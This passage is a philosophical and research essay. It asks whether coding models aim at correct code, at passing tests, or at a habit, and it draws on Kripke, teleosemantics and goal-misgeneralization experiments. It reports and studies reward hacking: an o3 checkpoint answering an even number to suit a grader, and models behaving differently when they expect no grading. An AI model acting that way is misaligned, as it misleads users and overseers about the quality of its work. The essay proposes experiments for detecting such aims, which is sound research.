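Every sum the person has done fits both addition and quus, and if they meant quus, they should now answer 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic is asking what fact about the person makes it true that they meant addition, not doubting their memory. Pointing to a general instruction in the person's mind doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret that instruction in the same way.

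The same can happen with code. Suppose no list in training had more than 57 delivery times, and define the "quedian" as the median for lists of up to 57 values and 5 for longer lists. A model that passed every test could have been aiming at the median or the quedian. Running its function on 60 values doesn't show which, because if the function returns the median, the sceptic can say the model was aiming at the quedian and made a mistake.

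Training rewarded code that passed the tests, so "whatever the tests would accept" is a much more plausible rival to "correct" than the quedian, which nobody seriously thinks models aim at.

### Whether there is a fact to find

Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what the person meant. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether a model learned to aim at correct code or at code that passes tests. Kripke himself rejected the conclusion that nobody ever means anything, but some philosophers accept milder versions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Daniel Dennett finds some indeterminacy of this kind unproblematic, and Bergman likens it to vagueness. On such a view, it could be indeterminate whether the model's state means "this works" or "this works on the inputs that tests cover", but there would still be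 a fact about whether the model works harder when it expects a grade.

Defenders of teleosemantics reply that a state's content depends on its function, which depends on what evolution or learning selected it for. Their standard example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. They disagree about what the frog's internal signal means, and their answers also differ for a coding model.

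Ruth Millikan bases a signal's meaning on how the animal uses it. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors when there was food in front of them, so the signal means that food is there. Stopping earned a model reward mainly when its code did what the task required, so the same reasoning favours reading the model's signal as "this works". Critics object that this method makes meanings too specific. Snapping at an infected fly didn't help either, so by this method the signal should mean "uninfected food". Millikan answers that the frog's eyes pick up no information about infection. Her answer is less helpful for a language model, which was trained on a lot of text about what tests usually cover and could well be sensitive to it.

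On Karen Neander's theory, what a state means depends on what the system can respond to. A frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value, so its signal means only that something small, dark and moving is there. A model can't detect the results of hidden tests, so on this theory its state isn't about them. But it can't detect correctness directly either. It responds to features of the request, the code and any output it has seen, so the state may mean only that the code looks like code that works. Neander designed her theory for perception, and it may not apply to a model's state.

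According to David Papineau, a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it. Test-based reward favoured passing the tests even when the program was wrong, which seems to support the view that the model aims to satisfy the grader. However, a desire usually has a chain of effects. In this case, the model writes a working program, the program passes and the reward goes up. Papineau later proposed that a desire is roughly for the most immediate effect that it has the function of producing. That would probably be the working program, but philosophers dispute whether the proposal settles which effect a desire is for.

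One way to choose among the links in such a chain is to ask which feature of the output made the difference in training. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses this standard to contrast text prediction, which selects for probable words whether or not they are true, with feedback from human raters, which selects against inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate. By the same standard, test-based reward selects against programs because they fail tests. This assumes that training is a selection process in the relevant sense. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes that as less clear than the resemblance between training and learning.

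Other philosophers look beyond past successes to what someone would do in new cases. Critics object that nobody has any disposition to add numbers too large for a human brain. Simon Blackburn replies that a glass can be disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it will never get there. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass could break there without changing its nature, whereas the person would need an impossibly large brain to add such numbers. This dispute matters little for coding models, because correct code and test-passing code can differ on short, ordinary tasks, and researchers can run copies of a model on as many of these as they like.

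Errors are a more serious problem. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If people's dispositions determine what they mean, this person is correctly calculating some function other than addition. Likewise, a model that always mishandles repeated values could be aiming at something other than the median, or aiming at the median and getting it wrong.

Jared Warren proposes counting only what people do in normal conditions, when nothing is interfering with their thinking. To apply this to a model, someone would have to decide whether graded or ungraded tasks are normal, and that decision could determine what they conclude the model aims at.

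David Lewis suggested that some meanings are more natural than others. Quaddition is a less natural meaning than addition because it switches to a different procedure at 57. This would rule out the quedian, but it would not rule out "passes the tests" in the same way, because that goal has no arbitrary switch and the simpler of two goals can be the one that nobody intended.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going right required the same moves. The researchers then separated the two goals by putting the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles,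 but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The success rate alone would have been misleading about whether the agent aimed for the coin, because an agent can also hit the coin by accident on its way past. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, an agent trained the same way got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

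Moving the coin also left more than one explanation, because the agent might have been trying to go right or trying to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which supports the explanation that it was trying to go right.

Removing the tests from a coding task is a weaker experiment than moving the coin. It is more like hiding the score but leaving the coin at the right-hand end, where an agent with either goal would still run right. When two agents had to rebuild a data table without an oracle, each would have had reason to make the columns sort and resize, whether it aimed to build a correct table or one that a grader would accept.

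Without tests, a model also lacks information it needs to find its mistakes, so worse code may reflect a loss of ability. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, could still see the coin and had the skill to reach it. A coding model may also still assume that hidden tests exist. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* notes more generally that if a model's behaviour depends on oversight, it is hard to observe how the model would behave without it. Behavioural tests then have to change what the model believes about oversight.

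A prompt can make the aims lead to different outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a user asking a late checkpoint of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata in the prompt revealed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Lack of ability can't explain this, since any such model can name an odd number. But this is a single chosen transcript, the grader was in plain view, and a model could mistake such metadata for part of its instructions.

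### How far an unfinished library should move belief

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change someone's confidence in each view:

P(view | observation) = P(observation | view) × P(view) / P(observation)

Suppose someone starts with equal confidence in the three views, then learns that an agent without an oracle built a sound but incomplete library. Each view can explain this result, though habit explains it slightly better. The table compares it with a more informative result, in which researchers teach one copy of a model that its work will be graded and another that it won't, and the copy that expects no grade leaves out far more. All the probabilities are invented for illustration.

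| View | Confidence at the start | Chance of an incomplete library | Confidence afterwards | Chance that the "never graded" copy leaves out far more | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness target | 33% | 0.50 | 31% | 0.03 | 4% |
| Trained habit | 33% | 0.60 | 38% | 0.07 | 10% |
| Grader-directed aim | 33% | 0.50 | 31% | 0.60 | 86% |

The incomplete library is about equally likely on every view, so it hardly helps us decide between them. The difference between the copies is strong evidence against two of the views, because it would be surprising if either were true.

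More libraries of the same kind would add less evidence than one might expect. If the six runs without the oracle were independent, they would multiply the odds of the habit explanation by about 3 (1.2⁶), raising confidence in it to 60 percent. But they came from two agents working on one task, so whatever made one run stop early probably affected the others too.

The belief experiment is also less informative if it finds no difference. With the same invented numbers, that result would have a probability of 0.40 if the model's aim is grader-directed, and 0.97 and 0.93 on the other two views. Confidence in a grader-directed aim would fall to 17 percent, but the other two views would be almost level, at 42 and 40 percent.

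Langosco and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning to define the failure they study. They compare how probable a behaviour would be if it came from an agent pursuing a goal with how probable it would be if it came from a "device", a fixed policy that pursues no goal, much like a trained habit. In a small grid world, one policy had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. They calculated about a 7 percent chance that this policy was an agent. Another policy reliably walked to where the goal used to be, and its chance was above 99.9 percent. The researchers say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that it is hard to choose sensible starting probabilities for the possible goals. Both problems would be severe for a coding agent.

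### Four stronger probes

Four kinds of experiment would separate the views better than removing tests does.

| Experiment | Correctness target | Trained habit | Grader-directed aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the belief that work will be graded | Same care | Same care | Less care without a grade |
| Ask for something that a familiar habit gets wrong | Code follows the request | Code follows the habit | Code follows the request if the model expects the grader to check it |
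| Train matched copies with different rewards | Both copies do what the user asks | Each copy repeats what its own reward favoured | Each copy suits its own grader and adapts to a new one |
| Shift an internal signal towards "not working" | Model looks for the fault | Model finishes on schedule | Model looks for the fault if it expects the grader to notice |

The main confound in changing a model's belief about grading is that documents describing some work as ungraded may also suggest that nobody needs it. A model that aims at correctness could then reasonably do less. If this raised the chance of a difference to 0.2 under both of the other views, the same result would leave 60 percent confidence, instead of 86, that the model aims to satisfy the grader.

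Researchers could reduce this problem by setting the two considerations against each other, much as Højmark and colleagues set graders against users. One copy of the model would learn that nobody grades such work but people depend on it. The other would learn that a strict grader scores the work before users throw it away. The first copy should take more care if the model aims at correctness, and the second should if it aims to satisfy a grader. If the model acts from habit, the copies should take equal care. The task must also be within the model's ability, because if both copies fail at it, researchers can't infer their aims from the equal results.

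Researchers can also change what a model expects by adjusting its internal states, but the results can be hard to interpret. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a direction in Qwen3.6-27B that separates prompts where automated grading is promised from prompts where a human judge is promised. Steering along it changed how often the model made false statements and exploited flaws in its reward, among other things. The researchers say they aren't sure what this means. The direction may also represent something other than a belief about grading, such as an association with exam-like text.

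A task can make a familiar habit wrong. Suppose a user wants a median function that always returns a recorded delivery time. For an even number of values, it should return the lower of the middle two instead of their average. Given 10, 20, 30 and 40, the right answer is 20, but the usual formula gives 25.

If the model's function returns 25, the model may have misunderstood the request. To check, researchers could ask it in a separate conversation what the function should return for those four values, and which of two finished programs meets the request. If it answers both correctly but keeps writing the usual formula, misunderstanding is a poor explanation. The model could still be aiming to satisfy a grader, because it may expect standard tests for a median function. The experiment therefore needs requests for which no standard tests exist.

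A persistent mistake can also come from a misplaced goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned rewards by opening chests, each of which needed a key. The agents trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. They found their way to the keys through unfamiliar mazes, so they weren't repeating a fixed sequence of moves.

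**Training matched copies on different rewards.** Researchers have also made this kind of comparison in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to seek the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

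In a coding experiment, two copies of a model could train on the same requests, all of which ask for a clear error message when the input is invalid. Hidden tests would check the message for only one of the copies. Both copies would then receive new requests for error messages, without tests. If the second copy left the messages out, that would be evidence against the view that it aims at correctness. Telling it that a strict reviewer will check every message would help distinguish the remaining explanations, since a model that aims to satisfy a grader should start writing the messages, while a model acting from habit probably wouldn't. Zhang's comparison of weak and strict tests had a similar design, but it measured only accuracy on short problems.

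The second copy would also have had less useful practice at writing error messages, so it might leave them out or get them wrong for lack of skill. Researchers could test for this by giving both copies an oracle that checks the messages. If the second copy then writes them as well as the first, it has the skill, though it may still be worse at noticing when to use it. They would also need several pairs of copies, because two training runs can differ by chance.

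To test whether a model aims at correct code or only at satisfying the grader, researchers could shift its internal correctness signal to indicate a fault and also train it to believe that the grader never notices faults of that kind. A model that aims at correctness should still look for the fault, whereas one that aims only to satisfy the grader could submit the code as it is.

Steering can damage a model's general ability to write code, as it did in earlier attempts. The researchers should therefore record whether the model reopens its files and runs more checks, not whether it improves the code. They should also compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size, because a disturbed model may reopen files and run checks aimlessly.

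CoinRun gives another reason for caution about internal signals. The agent was trained with a critic, a component that predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest near the end wall, where the coin had always been, and removing the coin made no clear difference to them. But when the wall was permeable, the agent ran straight through it, away from the states with the highest predicted reward. Similarly, a signal inside a coding model could closely track whether code works while something else determines when the model stops.
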